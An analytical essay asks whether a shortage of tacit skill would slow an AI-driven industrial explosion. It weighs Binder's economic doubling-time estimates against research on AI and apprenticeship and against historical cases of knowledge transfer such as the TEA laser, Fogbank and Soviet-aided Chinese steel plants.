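| What the calculation includes | Years to double, plants run as they do now | Years to double, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Adding the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Adding construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
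| Letting people consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast output could grow. Even if robots and computing cost ten times what Binder assumes, output would double in about two years at present operating hours. Tables for other industrial countries give similar results, with Germany slowest at 1.8 years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to staff additional factories.

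A doubling time of about a year applies only after the economy has shifted toward machinery and construction. Machinery would have to rise from about 1 percent of US output to 17 percent, and construction from under 5 percent to nearly 20. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from the actual US economy, keeps consumption at its present level and puts everything else into growth. Machinery and metal production double within months. Energy production, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes 2.4 years to double if plants run around the clock, or about 4 years with realistic construction delays. The next doubling takes about two more years.

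Binder also considers methods that suit machines better than people. Automated plants would not need offices or driver's cabs, and in a fast-growing economy it would make sense to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The estimate assumes only technology that exists now or existed in the past, apart from the robots and AI systems that replace the workers.

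### What the tables leave out

The strongest objection to Binder's calculation is that input-output tables record what a factory buys but not the knowledge its workers need to use it. For each dollar of yearly wages for physical work, the model adds about ten cents' worth of robots and five cents' worth of computing equipment. A toolmaker who earns twice as much as a cleaner therefore counts as twice as much of the same labour. The model leaves out the years the toolmaker spent learning the trade.

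The omission matters more because the industries that Binder needs to expand fastest, which are machine building, metalworking and construction, all rely heavily on skilled trades. The figures for these industries come from established plants with experienced workers. A new plant usually wastes more material and gets less out of its equipment until its workers have learned to run it. The Horndal ironworks' input-output figures would have been quite different before and after its fifteen years of rising productivity. Leontief's success with steel does not answer this objection, because many of the steelworkers in 1950 had already been steelworkers in 1945.

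One of Binder's refinements lets many industries choose the cheapest method from the US tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Older methods used more labour and less machinery, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. But the 1947 table lists what a steel mill bought, not how to run it, and the people who knew how have retired or died. AI systems might recover the old methods from manuals and experiments, but nobody knows how long that research would take.

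Binder would probably reply that AGI has this know-how by assumption. The definition requires that people can hand the system a task "as you would to a skilled employee or contractor" and expect competent work. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says the calculation assumes that researchers have already done the work of creating AI and robot workers. On this view, if the robots did not know how to set up a lathe, AGI would not yet have arrived.

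This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the calculation cannot show that AI will get around the shortage of skill, because it assumes that AI has already done so. Binder comes close to accepting this in saying that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics". In August 2026 Binder thought that AI systems were not yet close to AGI.

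A better reply is that machines can copy what they learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a robot could arrive at a factory already trained. If one AI system learned to recognise a crooked die, every other system could soon do the same, whereas each human apprentice has to start again. This would weaken the claim that practical knowledge spreads slowly, even if AI systems had to acquire it through costly practice in real workshops. Copying would help least with facts about a particular place, such as a lathe's misaligned centres, but a competent newcomer can find those out fairly quickly.

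Learning would still take time, and Binder's model suggests how much that could matter. Binder assumes the United States has a mature automated economy from the first day, but grants that early projects may take longer while automated construction techniques "are still being learned". In the model, energy production would double in 2.4 years if new plants worked immediately, but in 5.6 years if they took an average of one year to become productive. Binder also sets a minimum delay for chip plants because the share of usable chips rises only gradually after a plant opens. The series counts this among the limits set by physics, but it seems at least as much a matter of process knowledge, since engineers raise that share by finding out what is going wrong.

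The sharpest dispute in the comments on the series was also about chips. A reader suggested that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to fast growth. Binder replied that chip making needs only a small part of an automated economy's capital, so it could expand greatly with few resources, but conceded that the model might hide a problem inside a larger industry. The reader doubted that extra spending could make up for the difficulty of expanding such a complex industry so quickly. The reader has the better argument here, because an industry's share of spending is a poor measure of how hard it is to learn, and an economy can depend on a product it spends very little on.

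Binder argues that most such difficulties would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. Taking a few years to put AGI to use would make little difference, in Binder's view, when nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and growth could continue for a long time even if people still had to do one task in twenty. But a shortage of skill would cause just such a delay, and Binder's calculation is compatible with a period in which AI produces so many designs that factories cannot keep up.

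The tables also show only how quickly industry could make more of what it already makes, whereas many AI-generated designs would be for new machines. In July 2026, Epoch AI suggested addressing the lack of estimates for particular technologies by defining one technology precisely, stating how many AI workers there are and what machinery they control, and then working out the time or resources they would need. The only public example it knew of was another study by Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

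Epoch AI defends this kind of work with examples from the history of spaceflight, and admits it picked them because they succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough to travel in space. The calculation was right, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. Few people were trying for much of that time, so it is hard to say how much of it went into learning to build the engines.

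## The case that AI will shrink the skilled workforce

Most people become skilled by first doing simple work for someone who already is. If AI systems take over the simple work, employers have less reason to hire beginners, and fewer beginners become experts. Some economists therefore expect AI to worsen skill shortages. With AI, a factory might produce more this year but have fewer people in twenty years who can make an unfamiliar part correctly.

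This would require a long period in which AI could replace beginners but not experts. If robots could soon do everything a machinist does, a shortage of young machinists would not hold production back.

### How novices pay for training

Luis Rayo, a professor of strategy quoted in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), describes a master who agrees to train an apprentice in return for a period of work at less than its full value. In a machine shop, the apprentice might saw bar stock, remove burrs and load machines while seeing things that nobody has written down, such as how the machinist deals with a bad first piece.

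Other ways of paying for training are difficult. Few novices have savings, and lenders are wary of funding training in tacit knowledge because they can't repossess the knowledge or easily check that anyone taught it. Employers worry that if they pay to teach a general skill, a rival will hire the worker away, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that employers get around this by having juniors earn money for the firm as they learn. For example, a law firm can charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts.

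Experts also have limited time to teach, and novices seem to learn more when they work near experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, by the economist Enrique Ide, cites a study of a large American company that closed some offices and later called people back. Younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away, as Becker would have predicted.

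### Why output could rise now and fall later

Ide models this exchange mathematically. In the 2026 revision, everyone spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Experts differ in skill, and each needs a fixed set of routine tasks done, some by machines and the rest by novices. A novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.

Suppose a trade has 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert needs two novices. Only 50 experts can find enough help. In Ide's model these are the best 50, so all the novices learn from the better half of the experts. If machines take over a quarter of the novices' work, each expert needs only 1.5 novices, and about 67 experts can operate. Output rises immediately because the machines do routine work better and 17 more experts are producing, but some novices now learn from less skilled experts who previously had no trainees.

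If n is the number of novices per expert, output eventually grows by a factor of

n^θ

in each period, where θ measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. With Ide's value of 0.5 for θ, growth per period falls from 41 percent when n is 2 to 22 percent when n is 1.5. Nobody in this example loses a job or gets less practice. The whole loss comes from novices having worse teachers on average.

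In Ide's numerical example, machines are twice as productive as novices and reduce n from 1.7 to 1.2. By the model's equations, output immediately rises by about 68 percent. Growth then falls from 30 percent per period to 10 percent, and after three periods output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines.

Experts might still automate, because novices can't pay them enough not to. The best mentors have more applicants than places, but the most a novice without money can offer is to work for free. That labor may be worth much less than the novice's future skill, and less still than the value of that skill to the people the novice will later teach. Ide shows that automation can therefore leave society worse off if people give enough weight to the future.

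The 2025 version includes estimates for the United States. Ide assumes that output per person normally grows by 2 percent a year, that 65 percent of this growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. The early gains in the table come from two published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity.

| Entry-level tasks automated | Fall in yearly growth | Output after 10 years | Output after 100 years |
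|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.05 percentage points | 0.7 percent higher | 3.8 percent lower |
| 30 percent | 0.35 percentage points | about 7 percent higher | 19.8 percent lower |

Ide offers these figures as illustrations rather than forecasts. They leave out new kinds of junior work and any boost that AI gives to innovation. Even if the figures are accurate, the losses are small and slow compared with the changes that Binder or Davidson and Hadshar expect. They would hardly affect whether skill holds back AI-designed products in the 2030s. They would matter if industry still needed human experts several generations from now, and Ide thinks today's tacit knowledge is unlikely to become entirely irrelevant.

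The model may also fit some trades poorly. It predicts continued long-run growth only if a few experts are enormously better than the rest, which is more plausible for investment bankers than for welders. If welders' output roughly follows a bell curve, copying the best ones brings diminishing gains with or without automation, so there is less growth for automation to reduce.

Ide also considers a case in which the result reverses. An expert who needs fewer novices on each project might take on more projects, and the best experts could then train more people than before. For instance, a machinist who supervises five automated lathes might have more use for a trainee than one who runs a single manual lathe.

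### When training still pays

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) looks at the bargain between one master and one apprentice. AI does simple work almost for free, which raises the level a beginner must reach to be useful. Rayo says "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI may also make a fully trained worker more productive, so the apprentice would have more to learn and the master more to gain.

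Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a trained worker using AI with the output of AI alone. If the first is more than e (about 2.72) times the second, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. A later summary of their paper, *Training in the Age of AI*, replaces AI's own output with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, which is nearly the same.

A simplified version of the bargain shows why e appears. Suppose the apprentice works without pay but can leave at any time and earn whatever they are then able to produce. A master who taught everything in the first week would probably lose the apprentice in the second. To prevent this, the master holds back enough knowledge that finishing is always worth at least as much as leaving. If both discount future income at a yearly rate r, an apprentice with T years to go will stay only if their present output is no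 more than

e^(−rT)

of a trained worker's output. Longer training gives the master more years of free work, but the apprentice has to start at a lower level. The best choice for the master is T = 1/r. At a discount rate of 20 percent, training takes five years, and the apprentice starts at 1/e, or about 37 percent, of a trained worker's output.

An AI system that can do less than 37 percent of the trained worker's output does not change this plan. If it can do half, an apprentice who produces less than that is no use to the master, so the apprentice must start out producing half, and the training shrinks to about three and a half years. AI that passes 37 percent therefore doesn't end an apprenticeship, but each further improvement leaves the master with less knowledge to exchange for work. Garicano and Rayo warn that whole careers could collapse this way.

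By this test, most manual trades look safe for now. An AI system without a robot can't cut a thread, so its output alone in a machine shop is close to zero and the ratio is enormous. Apprenticeships in machining or welding would be threatened only when robots could do the junior work cheaply. Junior engineers are more exposed, because software such as MillBill already drafts process plans that beginners might otherwise draft as a way to learn.

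Rayo suggests that apprentices could accept lower pay for some time after training, or that governments could offer grants or loans. Both would be expensive. Rayo would prefer that universities teach general principles, so that graduates can already do more than AI when they start work. That may suit law better than machining, where much of what beginners lack is practice.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

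Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examine payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

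The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use AI to assist their own work. Ide's work and Garicano and Rayo's would both lead one to expect these patterns.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also score occupations on the kind of knowledge they require. They measure codified knowledge mainly by formal education and tacit knowledge mainly by experience and on-the-job training. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the pattern for experienced workers remains after they control for the share of graduates in each occupation.

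It is much less certain that AI caused the fall in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and give several reasons for caution:

- Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates halves this difference, and in a second sample of firms it cuts it from 19 points to 6, which could be chance. Education might be the real cause. It might also be how AI has its effect, since language models are best at what schools teach.
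- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT appeared. The fall has since gone well past the pre-pandemic level, however, so it is more than a correction.
- The gap is larger in this payroll sample than in national surveys.
- Another research team found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the link in their own data.

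Other studies are divided. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, with no change for senior staff. Research in Denmark found that chatbots had spread widely and changed how people worked, but had little measurable effect on earnings. McKinsey Quarterly reports a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders. A third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from, but those who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring in 2026 outnumbered those who expected a decrease by nearly three to one.

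Most of this evidence comes from office work. The exposed occupations include software development, customer service and bookkeeping, while occupations such as construction have low exposure. The closest evidence Ide cites on factories is from Brazil, where AI appears to have displaced younger workers in administrative jobs but helped them in production jobs. The fall in hiring is therefore weak evidence about apprentices in the trades.

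### What people learn when a machine helps

A machine can also interfere with training without replacing the trainee. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), the management researcher Matt Beane observed surgery at five hospitals over two years and conducted interviews at 13 others. In traditional open surgery, trainees learned well by taking on a growing share of each operation. A surgical robot lets a senior surgeon do most of the work alone from a console, and Beane says in a UC Santa Barbara article that trainees "get ten to twenty times less practice" as a result.

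Some trainees became skilled anyway by practising on simulators, watching recordings of operations, or operating near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane writes in The Conversation that these trainees became narrow specialists, although most were heading for jobs that needed general skills. He adds that senior surgeons gave more time at the console to trainees who could already operate well, which left less for those who were struggling.

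These robots were not AI systems, and a person still controlled every cut. The case is useful because surgery is manual work and the hospitals were still trying to train people. A factory machine that lets one expert work without a helper could have the same effect, even if the factory kept hiring apprentices.

The clearest evidence about AI comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50 percent, and the other group averaged 67 percent (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

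The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. A novice who has to work out why a shaft came out thicker at one end is in a similar position.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The seven people who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent. Four who had it write all the code finished fastest and averaged 39 percent. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, were the slowest and averaged 24 percent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, better learners may have chosen better methods.

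Shen and Tamkin gave people at most 35 minutes for a task, told them to work as fast as possible, and tested them immediately afterward. An apprentice has years to learn, usually with someone who wants to teach them. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so the trial is better evidence of how experienced people pick up a new tool than of how beginners learn a trade.

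Car repair provides a little evidence. *Teaching and learning in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a 2019 French study of garages where mechanics use a diagnostic device. The device compares the car's sensor readings with a database of past faults and gives the mechanic a repair procedure. About 90 percent of mechanics used it only in this basic way, which was easy to teach and worked well for simple, familiar faults. In 30 to 40 percent of cases it did not work, and the mechanic needed much more time to investigate. If trainees mainly follow the device's procedures, they may get little practice for those cases. However, these figures do not show that anyone's skill declined.

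### Can AI teach, and will more people learn trades?

AI might make up for some lost training by teaching. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) lists studies in which AI helped the least experienced or least skilled people most. They include one of 5,179 customer-support agents and another of 4,867 software developers, who completed 26 percent more tasks with an AI assistant. In a study of taxi drivers, AI reduced the time spent looking for passengers only for the less skilled drivers, which narrowed the gap between them and the best drivers by 14 percent.

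These results show how well people work while they have the tool. A taxi driver who always follows the tool's directions may not learn where to find passengers. Shen and Tamkin cite two earlier experiments, on writing and on data analysis, in which the gains disappeared once people had to work without AI.

Evidence from longer use of AI may be more encouraging. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had enabled them to do. About 37 percent described taking on work that had been beyond them. Developers also reported learning new skills with AI and writing down their previously unwritten standards to guide it. Newcomers could read those notes too, and might learn from them some of what AI prevents them from picking up by watching others. But the survey records what developers believe they learned, and nobody tested whether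 they had learned it.

In Ide's 2025 model, AI assistants of this kind help people who missed out on good training early in their careers, but also give novices less reason to seek such training. Whether this is a problem depends on how often the assistant fails. A novice who threads shafts under AI direction, as Davidson and Hadshar imagine, may never need to work alone if the advice is nearly always right. If the assistant fails as often as the French diagnostic device, the shop will still need someone who learned to find faults without it.

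AI could even increase the number of people who learn a trade. If graduates find office jobs harder to get, more young people may decide to become electricians or machinists. The payroll records are consistent with such a shift, since young people's employment grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed occupations while their total employment fell by 2 percent. But those occupations also include many jobs that don't lead to a trade, so the figure doesn't measure how many young people started an apprenticeship.

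More applicants would not necessarily mean more skilled workers, because someone still has to train them. If experienced machinists are already teaching as many people as they can, extra applicants will mostly lengthen the wait for training. AI could help by explaining drawings, drafting plans and answering routine questions, so that machinists have time to supervise more trainees in the work they have to learn by hand.

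## Whether documents and machines suffice without training

The time experienced workers spend teaching matters much less if newcomers can learn the same things from manuals, drawings and the machines themselves. In several historical cases, people had documents or equipment but nobody to show them what to do. Factories that receive a design from an AI system may often be in this position, because nobody will have built the product before.

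### Copying a laser from published papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had not gone much above half that pressure, because a current in dense gas tends to form an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians avoided arcs by using very short pulses and sending the current across the laser instead of along it. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

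By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built copies of the TEA laser or were trying to. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed their members and later the North American scientists they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

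In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what a laser's circuit diagram leaves out. One part of the laser is a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge. Someone working only from the diagram would naturally put it on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. The lead would be too long, and its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. A person who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

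Anyone could write that instruction down once they knew it mattered, but the people with working lasers often did not know what mattered. One of the Canadians realised only from long experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders at the time thought unimportant. A scientist who had helped develop a later version had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

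Written information could also mislead. For one laser model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. One British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had made one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

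Some of the difficulty came from rivalry. British university scientists feared that bigger laboratories would overtake them, so they answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article contains enough to prove that its authors built the device, but never enough for anyone else to build one. The two Canadian firms that bought manufacturing rights received continuing advice as well as engineers' drawings.

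Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins acknowledges that the laser was probably an unusually good illustration of his argument. It was so new that few scientists had learned the relevant skills in their training. They could also telephone someone with a working laser, so they had little reason to persist with papers alone. Collins does not claim that success without help was impossible. One British laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so skilled people could come close to inventing the laser on their own.

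Better documents might have helped too. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university group set out to follow the article but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

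Sapphire keeps ringing for a very long time once it starts vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, and wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), no Western laboratory measured more than about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

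To measure the Q of sapphire, a scientist hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and records how fast the vibration dies away. Friction in the thread or its clamp also drains energy, which makes the Q look lower than it is. Poor technique therefore produces a low but believable result instead of an obvious failure.

In 1998 a team from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Moscow researchers then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high measurement of sapphire's quality factor (Q). The Russian researcher returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after a further week they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

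The table gives some of what the Glasgow team learned by watching.

| What the Russian did | Why the Glasgow team had not learned it from publications |
|---|---|
| Pumped air out for half as long before trial runs | Published reports are unlikely to mention the vacuum in trial runs |
| Hung the crystal on a very short thread | The Russians' book had a diagram of this, but it looked schematic |
| Kept making tiny adjustments for days after the readings had settled | Scientists have no exact way to describe how much care to take |
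| Judged by eye how much grease to put on the thread | Nobody could specify the amount |

The Russians' book did explain that a film of grease, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow team found by trial and error that only some people had suitable skin.

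The visits also gave the Glasgow team a reason to keep trying. Between visits, the team spent three weeks hanging a crystal the Russian had left behind in twenty different ways, and never got above about 20 million. When they wrote to Moscow, they learned that this crystal was not as good as the Russian had told them. They had watched him work and trusted him, so they did not conclude that the original claim was false, though that would have been reasonable. Collins suggests that papers could provide some of this encouragement by reporting how many attempts were needed and how often the experiment still failed, which would take a few lines.

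This case supports the claim that contact matters, but not the claim that practical knowledge must spread slowly. About three weeks of working together ended years of failure. The Glasgow scientists were already experts in closely related work but had lacked an opportunity to watch it being done. Contact may not have been essential, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently.

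### When the experts have left

Moscow still had people who could make the measurement, but an organisation that stops doing something for long enough may have nobody left who can teach it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the historical record and weapons designers' own recollections. It argues that if designers retire without training successors, the world will, in an important but qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. Anyone who started again would have to do some reinventing as well as copying.

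Experts underestimated the practical work from the beginning. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller, a fellow physicist, not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously enough. In a magazine issue about knowledge, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of training its staff and its work to preserve existing knowledge.

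The United States had a smaller loss of this kind with Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish one of its warheads. The main account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the nuclear stockpile, had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

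The NNSA recognised the danger in 2000 and planned to open a new factory early enough to allow two years for relearning the process. The factory started about a year late, and in March 2007 the staff found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was also a year late. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready during the delay.

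People disagree about how much of this to blame on lost knowledge. GAO mostly blames management, citing an unrealistic construction schedule, a dispute over safety rules and a programme manager who had no authority over the new factory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argued that the report showed mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise. In a reply that the group reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies that anyone forgot the recipe but concedes that the departure of experienced staff made a difficult job harder. It adds that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

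The dates help to separate the two explanations. The new factory started in about 2006, and the agency began making Fogbank successfully in the spring of 2008. Getting the process right took roughly the two years that the agency had originally allowed. Bad management explains why the programme had no time to spare, but it does not explain why the work took that long. Starting up a new factory would have taken some of that time even if every expert had stayed.

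Fogbank is a poor test of whether documents are enough, because the agency had so few. It is better evidence that an organisation can lose a skill within about twenty years and recover it with effort. The agency's review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

### Steel plants with machines but no teachers

Chinese steelmaking provides much stronger evidence. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a set of very large industrial projects, including twenty steel complexes with 304 plants in total. Each plant was meant to duplicate a Soviet one. The plants were supposed to receive blueprints and the best Soviet machinery, and Soviet experts would then spend three years on average training the engineers, supervisors and technicians.

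In July 1960, after a political quarrel, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. By then 98 of the steel plants had received both machines and training, and another 91 had received only the machines. The remaining 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows all three groups for forty years.

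Giorcelli and Li argue that accidents and delays determined which plants received machines and teachers. The comparison would mean little if officials had chosen the most promising plants. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment waiting to go to China. The Soviet experts had to learn to operate the new machines before they could teach anyone, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The Chinese government could not easily redirect help to its favourite plants, because the machines, the experts' knowledge and even the translators' vocabulary were specific to each project.

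The records support this account. In the year before their transfers were due, the three groups had similar output, productivity, steel quality and workforces. Their output and productivity had also followed the same trend over the previous five years. The comparison is therefore close to an experiment, although nobody assigned the plants to groups at random.

The planners meant Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan to have identical copies of a blast furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The Soviet team reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before it could visit Tangshan. A foreign specialist who toured the plants in the early 1960s found Baotou making high-quality steel with systematic quality control. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output.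 Taiyuan looked new from a distance but was still running on old equipment.

Across all 304 plants, Soviet machines alone made no clear difference to output for the first two years. Seven years after delivery, plants with only the machines produced 12 percent more steel than plants with neither machines nor training, but this advantage then shrank and was gone after twenty years. Compared with machines alone, machines and training together raised output by 7.9 percent within two years, 19 percent after twenty years, and 49 percent after forty. Productivity followed a similar path, so the trained plants were not simply using more workers or materials.

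The trained plants also scrapped less steel, and customers rejected less of their output. Soviet experts had taught workers there to take regular samples of the molten metal, which cut the time to determine its composition from 50 minutes to two. The workers could then correct a batch while still making it. The experts also taught preventive maintenance, which reduced unexpected stoppages.

The advantage lasted mainly because the trained plants kept improving. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign industry, they were the only group of the three to develop new steelmaking processes and replace obsolete Soviet machines with modern ones. Giorcelli and Li find a similar pattern in other industries. Across all the projects, firms that had received training produced about 42 percent more value in 1985 than firms that had received only machines.

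Historical figures from a command economy deserve some suspicion, since managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li use internal reports that other people in the industry checked, and they measure output in tonnes of steel, which customers could verify. False reporting would also have to differ among the three groups to produce these results, and such differences seem unlikely to account for a gap that grew for forty years.

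The gap of 49 percent after forty years amounts to about one percent a year. Plants without Soviet training still made steel, and for more than a decade they probably made more of it than they would have with their old equipment. Their workers had already been running steel plants with Chinese machinery. For workers with that experience, a lack of training reduced what they could produce with the new machines and the improvements they made later, but they could still run them.

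The study also cannot show that the missing knowledge was tacit. The Soviet experts taught the textbook subjects of mathematics, physics, chemistry, planning and statistical quality control. They also brought technical data and designs, and took their materials with them when they left. The untrained plants therefore lacked some codified knowledge as well as practical guidance. An AI system that could provide the chemistry and statistics would replace part of what the experts taught, so the result is less discouraging for a modern factory than it first appears.

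### A country that learned from books

Japan in the late nineteenth century is the best evidence for the power of documents. For *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of the world's technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could have found 71 technical books. Japanese readers were not much better off, and translators could not start immediately because Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery.

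The Japanese government paid to solve this problem. An office called the Institute of Barbarian Books published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger dictionary followed in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The word for telegraph combined the characters for "electric" and "message". Japanese gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s, then around 500, and later more than 1,000. About three-quarters of the translators of technical works were government employees. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

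Industry grew soon afterwards. Manufactured goods' share of Japan's exports stayed at about a quarter until 1883, then rose to around 60 percent by 1896. Japan had opened to free trade in 1858 and had carried out most of its well-known reforms by 1875, so neither explains the timing well.

Juhász and colleagues test the explanation by comparing how closely the wording of each industry's technical manuals matches that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A close match suggests that the industry had a lot to gain from reading about British technology. The match is close for textiles but not for charcoal. A Japanese industry one standard deviation higher on this measure had annual export growth 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth 1.2 points higher. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations. It also appeared, more weakly, in regions that spoke one of the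 four main technical languages, but on average not in other regions.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that know-how cannot be conveyed in writing. An 1851 manual described everything in a cotton mill, from the size of the building to the maintenance of each machine, and Japanese mill owners could evidently use such information. By 1910 Japan's modern textile mills produced nearly as much per unit of capital as Britain's.

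But the Japanese government also expanded schools and universities and hired foreign experts. Juhász and colleagues consider access to technical writing necessary but not sufficient, and add that a master spinner still has to demonstrate movements that no manual can fully describe. The number of foreign experts peaked by about 1875, well before exports took off, which suggests that teachers without books had not been enough. The delay may also have occurred because the people they taught needed ten or fifteen years to become senior engineers and managers. This is hard to rule out by comparing industries, because those with the most to learn from British patents also had the most to learn from British engineers.

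Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber without American drawings or help. Three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944. A team under the designer Andrei Tupolev took one apart, measured and drew its components, and had a copy flying by May 1947. The team had to recalculate the thickness of many parts because Soviet mills did not make sheet metal in American sizes.

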